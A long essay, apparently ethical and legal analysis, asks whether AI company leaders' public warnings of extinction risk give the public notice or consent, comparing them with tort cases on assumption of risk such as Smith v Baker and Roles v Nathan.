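# Whether Public Warning of AI Extinction Risk Gives the Public Notice, Consent or Neither

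## What the public has been told, and what notice and consent mean

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have warned publicly that such systems could one day kill everyone. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on this danger in 2023, and their companies are still building the systems. Extinction risk is the chance that AI systems kill all or nearly all human beings. Unlike the dangers on a medicine label or a building-site sign, it is one that no individual can avoid, even by never using a chatbot.

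A person who hears the warning faces the same danger as before, but now knows of it, and the speaker has been open about it. Both facts can matter a great deal in law and ethics. A patient who hears the risks of an operation and agrees to it has no complaint if one of them occurs through no fault of the surgeon. A resident who reads that a factory upstream may poison the valley's water can be just as well informed, but has not agreed to the risk and still has every reason to complain. The question for warnings about AI is whether their audience is more like the patient or the resident.

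### The warnings from 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman gave two of the early warnings. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, he wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a system pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out without malice, because it had a use for the resources they live on.

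In an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference that June, Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*). Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark as at least partly a joke. But Altman also said in the interview that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, so a listener could reasonably have taken the remark as a joke or as a serious warning.

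The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign, and that the Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told a reporter from the Australian broadcaster ABC that the Center published the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

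The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* contains little information. It includes no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. Readers can learn only from the signatories' job titles that some of the people calling for the risk to be reduced were also producing it.

Other remarks from 2023 were blunter and had smaller audiences. Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" on a venture-capital podcast, and he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong" (Capital Brief, *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*). Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not.

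By September 2025 Amodei's figure was 25%. At a summit in Washington, Jim VandeHei, the head of the news site Axios, asked for his "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). VandeHei had asked about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei's answer was vaguer, so the 25% is not a measurement of extinction risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use the shorthand to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess.

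The warnings of September and October 2026 went further. Two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon (who was resigning) and Evan Hubinger, said without hedging that AI could kill all humans, and Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic harm in its share prospectus.

The companies' usual reason for continuing is competition. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in July 2025 that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the people most mindful of AI's consequences might then lose control of its fate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the firms as stuck in a collective action problem that only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments could solve. That may well be accurate, and it explains why a worried company keeps building, but it doesn't establish what the rest of the world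 has agreed to.

### Notice, disclosure and consent

A person has notice of a danger if someone has told them they face it, or if they are in a position to know, whether or not they were paying attention. Anyone who followed the news in May 2023 had some notice of extinction risk by the second test, but far fewer people had notice by the first. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* complains of a large gap between expert worry and public knowledge. ControlAI has an interest in finding such a gap because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also describes millions of people learning only in September 2026 that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction.

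Disclosure is telling a person the facts about a danger that bear on a decision they have to make. A surgeon who describes the risks of an operation is disclosing them, because the patient must decide whether to have it. Someone who hears Amodei's 25% estimate can choose whether to pay for a chatbot, where to work and how to vote, but none of these choices alone makes any real difference to their own chance of dying. A warning is actionable if its audience can take effective and practical steps against the danger. Perhaps the AI warnings are actionable for a legislature, or for voters acting in large numbers, but not for any of these people acting alone.

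Consent is an act by which a person gives up a complaint about something that would otherwise wrong them. It must be voluntary, informed and revocable. A person can have full notice of a danger without consenting to it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström observes that the driver at least has the courtesy to ask, whereas Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. If the driver instead announced the 1% risk and accelerated without asking, the passengers would have honest notice, more precise than any AI company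 can give, but they would not have consented to the jump.

### The conditions of valid consent

Medicine and data protection both have fairly detailed standards for valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the medical version, in which a competent person who has heard and understood the relevant facts voluntarily agrees to a particular act under a particular description. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the European Union's privacy regulation, publishes a stricter checklist in *Consent under GDPR* (2026). The checklist was written for personal data, not extinction risk, but it is useful here because it states what each condition excludes. Six conditions recur in some form.

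The first is information, which does not have to include certainty. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn discuss proposals to seek informed consent for new nanomaterials, whose hazards scientists have not yet determined. If those proposals are sound, a company that honestly tells people it does not know the odds may have given them enough information.

Understanding is a harder condition to meet. A listener who cannot tell whether "really, really badly" means mass unemployment or the death of their children has not understood the risk, and is hardly to blame. Many listeners also assumed that the speakers were exaggerating. In a 2025 interview that Axios discussed in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei complained that nobody asks "what if they're right?" Philosophers disagree about how much this condition requires. Some hold that a doctor owes a patient only a fair opportunity to understand, so a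 clear explanation is enough even if the patient, through neglect, does not take it in.

Consent also requires a real alternative. The EDPB says that clicking "accept cookies" is not valid consent if a website hides its contents until the visitor clicks, because the visitor has no genuine choice. That visitor can at least go to another website, whereas the public cannot opt out of a risk of human extinction.

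Consent also requires an act that expresses agreement. Under the European rules, silence, inactivity, pre-ticked boxes and merely scrolling do not count. But some political philosophers have accepted tacit consent, which a person gives by silence or conduct instead of words. On that view, someone might argue that hundreds of millions of people have accepted the risk by using the products.

That argument conflicts with the condition that consent is limited in scope. Consent covers an act only as described, and a person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter has agreed to use a chatbot, not to let its maker build something far more powerful. Accepting one system also doesn't mean accepting the next. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk seems tolerable for one release, it would presumably seem tolerable for each later release from every company, and the risks add up. If the risks are independent,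 the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98 to the power n, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

Last, the person must be able to withdraw consent. A patient may change their mind even after agreeing several times, and the doctor must then stop. The EDPB says withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it. No AI company offers members of the public a comparable right, and nobody would be alive to use it after an extinction.

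Judging the warnings by individual consent alone sets too strict a standard. If each of eight billion people had to agree, one refusal would stop any project with worldwide effects, and Häggström accepts that much of the technology that made the world richer could not have gone ahead under that rule. He looks instead to collective consent, in which a group accepts a shared risk through a procedure such as a vote, and the result binds those who voted against. For AI, he thinks this would take elections with the risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither. Altman had something even larger in mind in 2016, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI wanted a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, a remark The New Atlantis later recalled.

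### Four things a warning can do

Warnings have uses besides obtaining consent, and the most familiar is to let people avoid danger, as a sign about thin ice does. The AI warnings are of little use for this. Altman said in 2016 that he prepared for survival partly in case AI attacked, which is repeated in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a November 2026 lawsuit against the leading AI companies. Private supplies might get someone through an epidemic, but they are a poor defence against an event that, by definition, kills nearly everybody.

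A warning can also let people agree to a danger, if someone is waiting for their answer, or let them organise against it. Several of the people issuing AI warnings have wanted the public to organise. In *AI Apocalypse?*, a news story carried by Value the Markets, Hinton said that he and others were trying to "wake people up" in the hope that ordinary citizens would push their politicians to act. Such a warning can succeed completely without any listener accepting the risk, and if anything it succeeds by getting listeners to refuse it.

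The remaining use is to shift blame if harm comes. "You were told" is a natural reply to an injured person, and courts recognise a version of it, called assumption of risk, when the person knew of a danger and freely accepted it. A warning can also count against the company that gave it, because the company cannot easily plead ignorance of a danger it has described. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Altman's words of 2015 and Amodei's 25% to show knowledge of the danger. No one would be left to blame or sue after an extinction, but shifting blame still matters for disasters that leave survivors and for how people judge the companies now.

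### Removing a complaint and weighing the benefits

People often confuse two defences of a risky project. The first is that the people at risk have no complaint because they agreed to it. The second is that the expected good outweighs the expected harm. Here, legitimating a risk means establishing the first defence. Medical ethics keeps the two separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, operating on a competent adult who refuses is normally impermissible, even when every doctor recommends the operation and the patient would be better off.

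Häggström also separates whether a risk is worth taking from whether people have agreed to take it. He borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still want AI development to go on. Aaronson put his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Suppose he is right and the true risk is 1%. He would then have a good argument that development is worth the gamble, but it wouldn't show that anyone else had agreed to it. People can also agree to a bad gamble. If the passengers in the car all told the driver to cross the bridge, they could hardly complain afterwards, even though saving five minutes isn't worth a 1% chance of death. The hopeful part of Amodei's answer, the 75%, concerns the benefits of AI and doesn't address the complaint that people never agreed to the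 risk.

### Do the warnings help to legitimate the risk?

The best argument that these warnings give the public notice is that AI companies could have cast doubt on the danger instead, as cigarette companies did. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts how the heads of several American cigarette firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to call for more research. Smokers whom the industry kept in doubt could complain about both the danger and the deception. The heads of AI companies described the danger of their products early, in Altman's case before his company existed, so the public can't complain that they hid the possibility of extinction.

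The argument then holds that, since individual vetoes are unworkable, the legitimacy of any shared risk must rest on something weaker, plausibly openness followed by a fair chance to object. Legislators have been able to read the one-sentence statement since May 2023, and they have the power to stop the companies. If they have not used that power, part of the public's complaint is against them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that having the opportunity to make a good choice often matters more than making one. On this view, the warnings are not consent, but no collective decision could be valid without them, and each year that a warned public lets development continue gives that development some legitimacy.

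Opponents reply that the companies announced the risk but never asked the public to accept it. Nobody offered the public a way to refuse, and a legislature that passes no law has not given consent. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in the country where the leading companies are based, and children cannot vote anywhere. On this view, sincerity makes a company's conduct worse, because a firm whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at one in four and proceeds is taking the risk knowingly, while a firm that overlooks a danger may only be careless. A September 2026 essay in Current Affairs states the practical conclusion in its headline, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Kayser-Bril goes further and treats talk of future catastrophe as the industry's way of handling the threat of regulation, as spreading doubt was for tobacco firms. If he is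 right, the companies deserve less credit for candour, though the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and many other academics on the 2023 statement are hard to explain as corporate strategy.

Much of this disagreement is about whether a power people hold only collectively, such as the power to pass a law, can count as the real alternative that each of them lacks alone. Even if it can, a public that has this power and hears the warning but does not act may have accepted the risk, disbelieved the warning or not yet found a way to organise, and these are hard to tell apart from the outside.

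## The quarry worker and the crane: knowing of a danger and agreeing to it

English judges in the late nineteenth century repeatedly had to decide whether a person who knows of a danger and stays near it has accepted it. The cases usually came from workplaces, where the injured worker had seen the danger every day and the employer could argue that he had been free to leave. In the leading case, Smith v Baker & Sons (1891), the worker won even though he could have left and knew much more about the danger he faced than most people know about AI.

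### Stones over the workmen's heads

Smith worked for a firm of railway contractors, drilling holes in rock. According to E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons [1891] AC 325*, he held the drill while two other men took turns hitting it with a hammer. Close by, another gang loaded stones into a steam crane, which swung them over where he was working. One stone fell and struck him on the head.

Smith's own evidence gave his employers their defence, because it showed that he knew of the danger and kept working. He told the court that slinging stones over the men was unsafe and that he had been at the work long enough to know it. The foreman had told the men to get out of the way of the stones, and Smith did so whenever he saw one coming or had enough warning. E-Law Resources reports that he had also complained, but in the Lord Chancellor's account of the evidence, a fellow workman complained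 and Smith heard it.

Smith sued in the county court under the Employers' Liability Act 1880, which let workers claim for some kinds of negligence by their employers. The employers asked the judge to throw out the claim because Smith had admitted knowing the risk, but it went to the jury. According to CaseMine's *Clarifying Volenti Non Fit Injuria in Employer-Employee Liability*, the jury cleared Smith of carelessness. It also found that he had not voluntarily undertaken the risk and that the employers were negligent, partly because they had no special means of warning the men while stones were passing overhead.

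Smith already had a general warning, since everyone on the site knew that stones might fall. But he didn't get a shout when a stone was on its way, which would have let him step aside. The public statements about AI extinction risk resemble the general warning rather than the shout.

The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict, holding that Smith had willingly accepted the danger. On 21 July 1891 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, restored the verdict. According to the summary in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons [1891] UKHL 2*, whether a worker has agreed to a risk is a question of fact, and continuing to work while knowing of the danger does not settle the question.

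Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, held that the employers had to show Smith's consent to the particular thing that hurt him, which was the swinging of stones over his head, without warning, while he was busy with the drill. He did not believe that Smith would ever have agreed to that. He rejected the employers' argument that knowing of a risk was enough to lose the right to complain. If it were, nobody run over in a London street could have recovered damages, because everyone who crossed knew about the traffic.

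Lord Watson asked whether Smith had agreed that, if he came to harm, "the risk was to be his and not his masters". A worker's conduct might show such an agreement, but Watson thought this depended on the nature of the risk and the worker's connection with it. A man who keeps operating a machine that he knows is defective, and injures himself by his own act, may well seem to have accepted the risk. Watson thought the case was different when the work itself is safe and the danger comes from another department, over which the worker has no control.

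Lord Herschell distinguished dangers that remain after an employer has taken reasonable care from dangers that the employer's negligence creates. A worker who takes on intrinsically dangerous work accepts the first kind. But the employer has a duty not to expose workers to "unnecessary risk", a phrase that Alexi's *The duty of taking care to provide proper appliances* quotes from Herschell's speech. The worker's staying in the job does not by itself release the employer from that duty.

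Lord Bramwell dissented. He proposed to set the legal maxim aside and treat the matter as a bargain. In his view, Smith had thought the pay worth the risk and had not bargained for compensation if he got hurt. If Smith had asked for six shillings a day instead of five because of the danger, and his master had agreed, he plainly could not have taken the extra shilling and then sued. Bramwell, who said he was ashamed to have to argue the point, could see no difference if the master refused the extra shilling and Smith carried on for five.

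This argument has some merit, because people do take dangerous jobs for money, and a worker whose wage already includes a premium for danger would be paid twice if he could also sue. The majority did not deny that a worker could make such a bargain, but they held that turning up for work did not prove that Smith had made one.

### Knowing and being willing

Baker & Sons relied on a defence named after the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means roughly that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. American lawyers call the defence assumption of risk. Lord Justice Bowen pointed out in Thomas v Quartermaine (1887), four years before Smith's case reached the Lords, that the maxim concerns a person who is willing (*volens*), not one who merely knows (*sciens*).

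Despite Bowen's distinction, the Court of Appeal found by a majority against Thomas, the injured man in that case. Thomas worked in a brewery, where an unfenced vat of scalding liquid stood beside a narrow passage. He was tugging at a stuck board when it suddenly came free, and he fell backwards into the vat. Bowen held that knowledge is "not a conclusive defence in itself", in the passage that *Employer’s duty to his workman injured at work* reproduces. He added that the defence is complete if the circumstances leave "no inference open but one", that the person met the risk voluntarily. A judge who distinguishes knowledge from agreement can therefore still infer agreement from little more than knowledge.

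*Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (Payne, 1957) dates the real change to Smith v Baker. Until then, courts treated a workman as having consented to any danger of the job that he knowingly faced without complaint. Afterwards, an employer who neglected a practicable precaution would almost certainly be liable, even to a worker who knew of the risk. According to Payne, judges did not state clearly until Bowater v Rowley Regis Corporation in 1944 that workers accept only the risks ordinarily incidental to their work. In that case, a council made a road sweeper take out a horse that had bolted before, despite his protests. Lord Justice Scott said that a person is truly willing only if he is free to choose, which requires full knowledge and no feeling of constraint.

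The defence now requires that the injured person knew of the particular risk, appreciated how serious it was and freely accepted it. CLIC's *Voluntary assumption of risk*, a public guide to the law of Hong Kong, describes the test of knowledge as subjective. The injured person must actually have appreciated the specific risk that materialised, even if a reasonable person would have done so. Acceptance means agreeing to release the defendant from legal responsibility, so a person can choose to do something dangerous without excusing anyone else's negligence. John Salmond's textbook on torts, in a passage Alexi quotes, treats knowledge of the danger as possible evidence of such an agreement, "but it is nothing more".

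British statutes make the same distinction for written notices. A business cannot use a contract term or a notice to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Knowing of such a notice, or even agreeing to it, does not by itself amount to voluntary acceptance of the risk. If a company printed its extinction warning on every screen and added that users proceed at their own risk, an English court would still need other evidence that anyone had accepted the risk.

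### When the defendant removes the alternatives

American law has a more explicit rule about freedom of choice in section 496E of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's systematic statement of accident law, which courts often follow although it does not bind them. Under section 496E, a person assumes a risk only by accepting it voluntarily. Acceptance is not voluntary if the defendant, through conduct that creates liability in tort, has left the person no other reasonable way to avert harm or to exercise a right that the defendant may not take away.

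A man carelessly sets fire to his neighbour's house, and she runs in to fetch her child, knowing exactly how dangerous that is. She has chosen to go in, but he cannot say that she accepted the risk, because his own wrong left her with no decent alternative.

The rule helps only people whose alternatives the defendant wrongly removed. A badly injured walker may have no way to reach a hospital except a lift from a passing driver who admits that the car's brakes are faulty. If the walker accepts, the walker has probably assumed the risk of the brakes, because the driver did not cause the lack of alternatives.

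Section 523 extends the defence to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A company that carries on such an activity is liable for the resulting harm even if it took every possible care. But a person who knew the risk and accepted it voluntarily cannot recover damages, however dangerous the activity. Knowledge and voluntary acceptance are easier to show for a worker who helps lay the charges than for a family living across the road.

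Both rules date from a period when assumption of risk could defeat a claim outright. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third), the fact that an injured person knew of a risk and voluntarily confronted it no longer provides a complete defence by itself, though a court may reduce the damages. In 1945 Parliament first allowed English courts to reduce damages for a claimant's own carelessness. They also prefer to do this, and the full defence seldom succeeds.

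### Two cases in which the worker lost

The full defence did succeed in ICI v Shatwell, which the House of Lords decided in 1964. Atiyah's *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria* (1965) sets out the facts. George and James Shatwell were brothers and qualified shotfirers, the workers who set off explosives in a quarry. Their job included testing detonators by wiring them to a meter. For years everyone had thought this harmless, until their employer, ICI, discovered a slight risk. New regulations then required shotfirers to test from a place of shelter. ICI gave the same instruction, arranged a lecture to explain the danger, and severely disciplined a man who ignored the precautions. Its pay system did not reward short cuts either.

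One day the brothers did not have enough wire to test from a safe distance. A third man had gone to fetch more and would have been back within minutes, but George suggested testing without waiting, and James agreed. The detonator exploded and injured them both. George sued ICI, arguing that James had helped to cause the accident and that an employer is liable for the wrongs of its employees. The lower courts awarded him half his damages. All five Law Lords held that he should get nothing, because he had willingly run the risk.

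The outcome does not seem unfair. George knew exactly what might go wrong, the danger came from his own act, and the safe alternative would have taken him only a few minutes. Atiyah also notes that the Lords set aside two earlier decisions against the defence because the employers in those cases had themselves been at fault, whereas ICI was blameless.

Holmes (1900), then chief justice of Massachusetts, decided a less comfortable case in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*. Lamson painted hatchets and hung them on a rack in front of him to dry. About a year before the accident, the company had put in new racks, and vibration from nearby machinery could shake the hatchets off their pegs. Lamson complained to the superintendent that the hatchets might fall on him. The superintendent told him in substance to use the racks or leave. Lamson kept working, and a hatchet fell on him.

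Holmes assumed that the racks were dangerous and that the company should not have used them, but he ruled against Lamson. Lamson had understood the danger better than anyone, and when the company told him he could leave, "He stayed and took the risk." He stayed partly because he feared losing his job, but this made no difference to the ruling.

The facts of Lamson's case are very like those of Smith's. Each man knew that the objects above him might fall, and kept working there. Holmes noted that the danger from the racks came entirely from their permanent condition, not from a negligent act by people in another branch of the business, a difference that would separate the two cases. Lamson could see the whole danger by looking at the rack, while Smith's safety depended, each time the crane moved, on how carefully other men had slung the stone and whether anyone called out.

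The cases also differ because the superintendent gave Lamson an ultimatum. Lamson heard the terms and kept working, which looks more like accepting an offer than anything Smith did. But if that decides the matter, an employer who answers a complaint with a threat is legally better off than one who ignores it.

I doubt these differences of fact explain the whole gap.

The two courts also disagreed about what makes a choice free. For Holmes, a worker who could leave had a choice, however hard it was for him to leave. English judges were already less sure. In Thrussell v Handyside (1888), Mr Justice Hawkins said of a man who worked beneath a similar danger that "his poverty, not his will" had accepted it. Under Smith v Baker, a court would probably have let a jury decide whether Lamson had accepted the danger.

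Legislatures later took most of these disputes away from the judges. Workers' compensation schemes paid for injuries regardless of who was at fault, and in 1939 Congress abolished assumption of risk as a defence to injury claims by American railway workers.

### A listener who has heard the AI warning

Suppose a nurse in Manila has read the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk and heard Amodei's 25% estimate. An AI system later causes a disaster that she survives, and the company responsible argues that she knew the risk.

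The company has a reasonable case that she knows of the danger. She knows that AI might kill everyone but doesn't know how, whereas Smith could point to the stones and the crane. Still, the Shatwells did not need to understand the chemistry of a detonator, and a court might not require her to know the mechanism either. But the test is subjective, so the company would have to prove knowledge person by person. Its argument would fail against her neighbour who never heard the warning, and against every small child.

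Courts have sometimes treated people as accepting risks they did not know about. Payne cites a 1951 case in which the court treated a six-year-old hit by a puck at an ice-hockey match as having consented to that risk. But the boy's father had brought him to the rink, whereas the nurse and her neighbour are exposed to the risk from AI without having gone anywhere to watch its development.

It is harder for the company to prove that the nurse appreciated the danger, because nobody knows how large the risk is. But a person can accept a danger without knowing the odds. In Morris v Murray (1990), the Court of Appeal held that a man who flew in a light aircraft with a very drunk pilot had accepted the risk of a crash, though he could hardly have calculated it. If the nurse understands that the danger is grave and its probability unknown, she may appreciate it as well as anyone can.

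The company's case fails because the nurse has not freely accepted the risk. Smith's employers could at least point out that he kept coming to work, whereas the nurse has only gone on living. If crossing a London street does not mean accepting the risk of careless drivers, staying alive with nowhere else to live can hardly mean accepting the risk of AI. Her danger also comes entirely from what Lord Watson would have called another department, over which she has no control.

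Section 496E also leads to the same result. A company needs the defence of assumption of risk only if its conduct was otherwise tortious. But if that tortious conduct left her no reasonable way to avoid the harm, her acceptance was not voluntary under that section. The company cannot avoid this by arguing that it was careful and that its activity was merely abnormally dangerous, because the Restatement's definition of tortious conduct includes activities that carry liability without fault. It would have to show that its conduct was not tortious at all, and the warning would not help it do that.

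Smith could have campaigned for safer cranes, but nobody in the House of Lords suggested that his failure to do so amounted to consent. The judges looked at what he could do about the stones while he was working under them. The same reasoning would seem to apply to the nurse, who cannot even vote where the companies are based, though the company might argue that she had an alternative because she could have campaigned for a law to stop it.

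A better reply for the company draws on Payne's own theory of the defence. Payne argues that consent to a risk is simply one of the circumstances that determine whether the defendant acted reasonably. The defence therefore depends on whether the defendant reasonably believed that the other person consented, rather than on whether that person did. A company would not have to show that eight billion people actually consented, but it would still need some ground for believing that they had. The owner of a hockey rink can cite the tickets people bought, while an AI company that has announced a danger and asked nobody's permission has little evidence to support such a belief.

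Under Payne's theory, a company could also argue that it acted reasonably because the benefits are large and no further precaution was practicable. This argument might defeat a negligence claim, but it would not show that the nurse had consented.

### Bramwell's bargain and the benefits of AI

Many people gain from AI, some of them greatly. Bramwell would argue that these gains compensate them for the risk. The nurse may use a chatbot to translate for her patients or plan her shifts. If she does so knowing the danger, perhaps she has made the same kind of bargain as a man who works under a crane for five shillings a day.

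If Smith had quit, he would have lost his five shillings but escaped the danger of stones swinging over his head. His decision to stay might therefore show something about how he weighed the wage against the danger, even if he had few other jobs to choose from. If the nurse stops using AI, she loses its benefits and still faces the whole risk. Her continued use shows only that she would rather face the danger with a chatbot than without one, and someone who thought the danger intolerable could sensibly make the same choice.

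She also cannot bargain for more money or for compensation in case of injury, as Bramwell said Smith could. Nobody has offered to negotiate with her, and a promise of compensation for extinction would be worthless anyway.

A defender of the bargain could widen the benefits to include new medicines and economic growth, which reach people whether or not they use AI themselves. But then the nurse can refuse neither the benefits nor the risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and broadcast entertainment to the whole street. He denied that enjoying the broadcasts obliged a resident to take a turn at running the system. Some philosophers disagree, and think that people who willingly take the benefits of a shared scheme owe something in return. But even if people have a duty to do their share, that is much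 less than agreeing to risk their lives. If there is a bargain here, its parties are whole societies, and someone with authority to speak for them would have to accept it.

The argument works better against people who build the systems. An engineer who believes there is a serious chance of extinction and keeps working for a large salary is knowingly helping to create the danger. Leaving would not make the engineer much safer, so the comparison with Smith's wage is still imperfect. George Shatwell is a closer match, since he helped to create the risk that injured him and could have refused to. Such an engineer would have a weak complaint against colleagues who took the same gamble. But George could give up only his own complaint. If the detonator had injured a passer-by, the brothers' agreement to take the chance would not have defeated the passer-by's claim.

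## The dangerous footbridge: warnings that leave no safe course of action

In *Roles v Nathan* (1963), a Court of Appeal case about the deaths of two chimney sweeps, Lord Denning imagined a building that visitors can reach only by a rotten footbridge over a stream. The owner puts up only a notice reading "This bridge is dangerous." A visitor reads it, crosses because there is no other way in, and falls through. Lord Denning said the owner would be liable, but would escape liability if there were a safe bridge a hundred yards away and the notice told visitors to use it.

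The first notice is true and the visitor understands it, but she can't use it to protect herself. The owner argues that a warning was all the care he owed her, whatever she thought of it. He isn't relying on volenti, the defence that the injured person accepted the danger. An AI company could likewise argue that it did its duty by telling the public about extinction risk.

### When knowledge was enough

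A few years earlier the owner of the bridge would probably have won. *London Graving Dock Co Ltd v Horton* (1951) concerned an experienced welder who worked for a subcontractor on a ship under repair. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Horton v. London Graving Dock Company, Ltd* (1951), he was in the fish house of a trawler, on staging that the repair company had put up. Horton knew the staging was inadequate and had complained, but the company had not improved it, and after about a month he fell. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that his full knowledge of the danger cleared the company, which did not also have to prove that he had accepted the risk free of any pressure.

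Smith v Baker, then sixty years old, still protected workers who sued their own employers. But Horton was suing the company in control of the ship, and in law he was only its visitor. Jones (1960), in *Liability to Contractor's Servant*, called the resulting distinction illogical. An employer had to prove that a worker knew of the danger and consented to it, while an occupier, the person in control of the premises, had to prove only that the visitor knew. According to Bailey (2011), in *Occupiers’ Liability*, Lord MacDermott objected in his dissent that the majority equated knowing with being willing. He and Lord Reid, the other dissenter, thought that whether a notice was enough should depend on the circumstances.

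The rule also gave occupiers an odd advantage. In Smith v Austin Lifts (1959), a fitter had to enter a rooftop machine room past a door hanging from a single hinge. His employers had reported the door to the occupiers four times. He tugged at it to see whether it would hold him, tried to climb in, and fell when it gave way. The Lords allowed his claim because he had known about the door without appreciating the full danger.

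Lord Denning explained the distinction by describing a man who has to cross a gap. The man can recover damages for a fall if he thought he would be all right as long as he was careful, but not if he crossed believing he would very likely fall however careful he was. A frightening and accurate warning therefore gave an occupier the best legal protection, even when the person warned had no way of using it. Under a rule like that, a blunt announcement that AI could kill everyone would protect a company better than a vague one.

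In 1954 a committee of judges, practising lawyers and academics sided with Horton's dissenters, and Parliament then reversed the decision in the *Occupiers’ Liability Act 1957*, as Bailey describes. Under section 2(4)(a), a warning does not by itself clear the occupier of liability unless it was "enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe". An occupier can therefore no longer win merely by showing that the visitor knew of the danger. Section 2(5) keeps volenti as a separate defence, so a visitor who willingly accepts a risk still cannot recover damages.

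A much less informative warning can pass this test when a completely honest one fails. "Please use the other bridge" doesn't mention rotten planks, but it would probably get most visitors across safely.

### The sweeps had somewhere else to go

The claim over the chimney sweeps' deaths failed because the men had a safe alternative. In December 1958 the brothers Donald and Joseph Roles were working on the flues of a coke boiler in the basement of the Manchester Assembly Rooms. Burning coke gives off carbon monoxide, which nobody can see or smell. A heating expert warned the brothers repeatedly about the gas, and at one point practically dragged them out. They told him they had been in the business all their lives and didn't need his advice. One Friday evening they arranged to finish sealing a hole in the flue the next morning. They came back that night instead, while the fire was still burning,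 and the gas killed them both.

The trial judge awarded their widows half damages, but the Court of Appeal awarded nothing. Denning thought the brothers would have been safe if they had followed the advice. Lord Justice Harman stressed that nobody had obliged them to work with the fire alight. They could have put it out or waited until morning. Lord Justice Pearson dissented because he read the evidence differently. He thought gas had already collected in the alcove where they were working and that they could not adequately guard against it. The judges disagreed about what the brothers could have done with the warnings, but none of them suggested that the number of warnings settled the case.

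Occupiers don't have to remove or announce every danger. In a more recent case, a man named Edwards had an accident while pushing his bicycle over a narrow historic footbridge, and the trial judge held that the council should have put up warnings. According to CMS's *Occupiers do not owe a greater duty to visitors than to trespassers*, the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a warning could only have pointed out what was already obvious to him and that altering the bridge would have been out of proportion to the risk.

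An AI company could take some comfort from the Edwards case, because an inadequate warning is not in itself a wrong. It only fails to excuse an occupier who has otherwise taken too little care, and a company that takes every reasonable precaution may have nothing to excuse. But the company would then have to defend its precautions, and its public statements about extinction would not help it do so. It could also hardly argue that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, since experts still disagree about whether the danger exists.

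The 1957 Act applies to premises, so no one could use it to sue over extinction risk. The footbridge comparison concerns only what a warning can do, and it slightly favours the companies because Denning's visitor, unlike the public, had at least chosen to approach the building.

### Injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid

American consumer law has a similar test for a much wider range of conduct. The statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018) bans unfair practices in commerce, and since 1994 subsection 45(n) has limited what counts as unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition (Fair, 2019).

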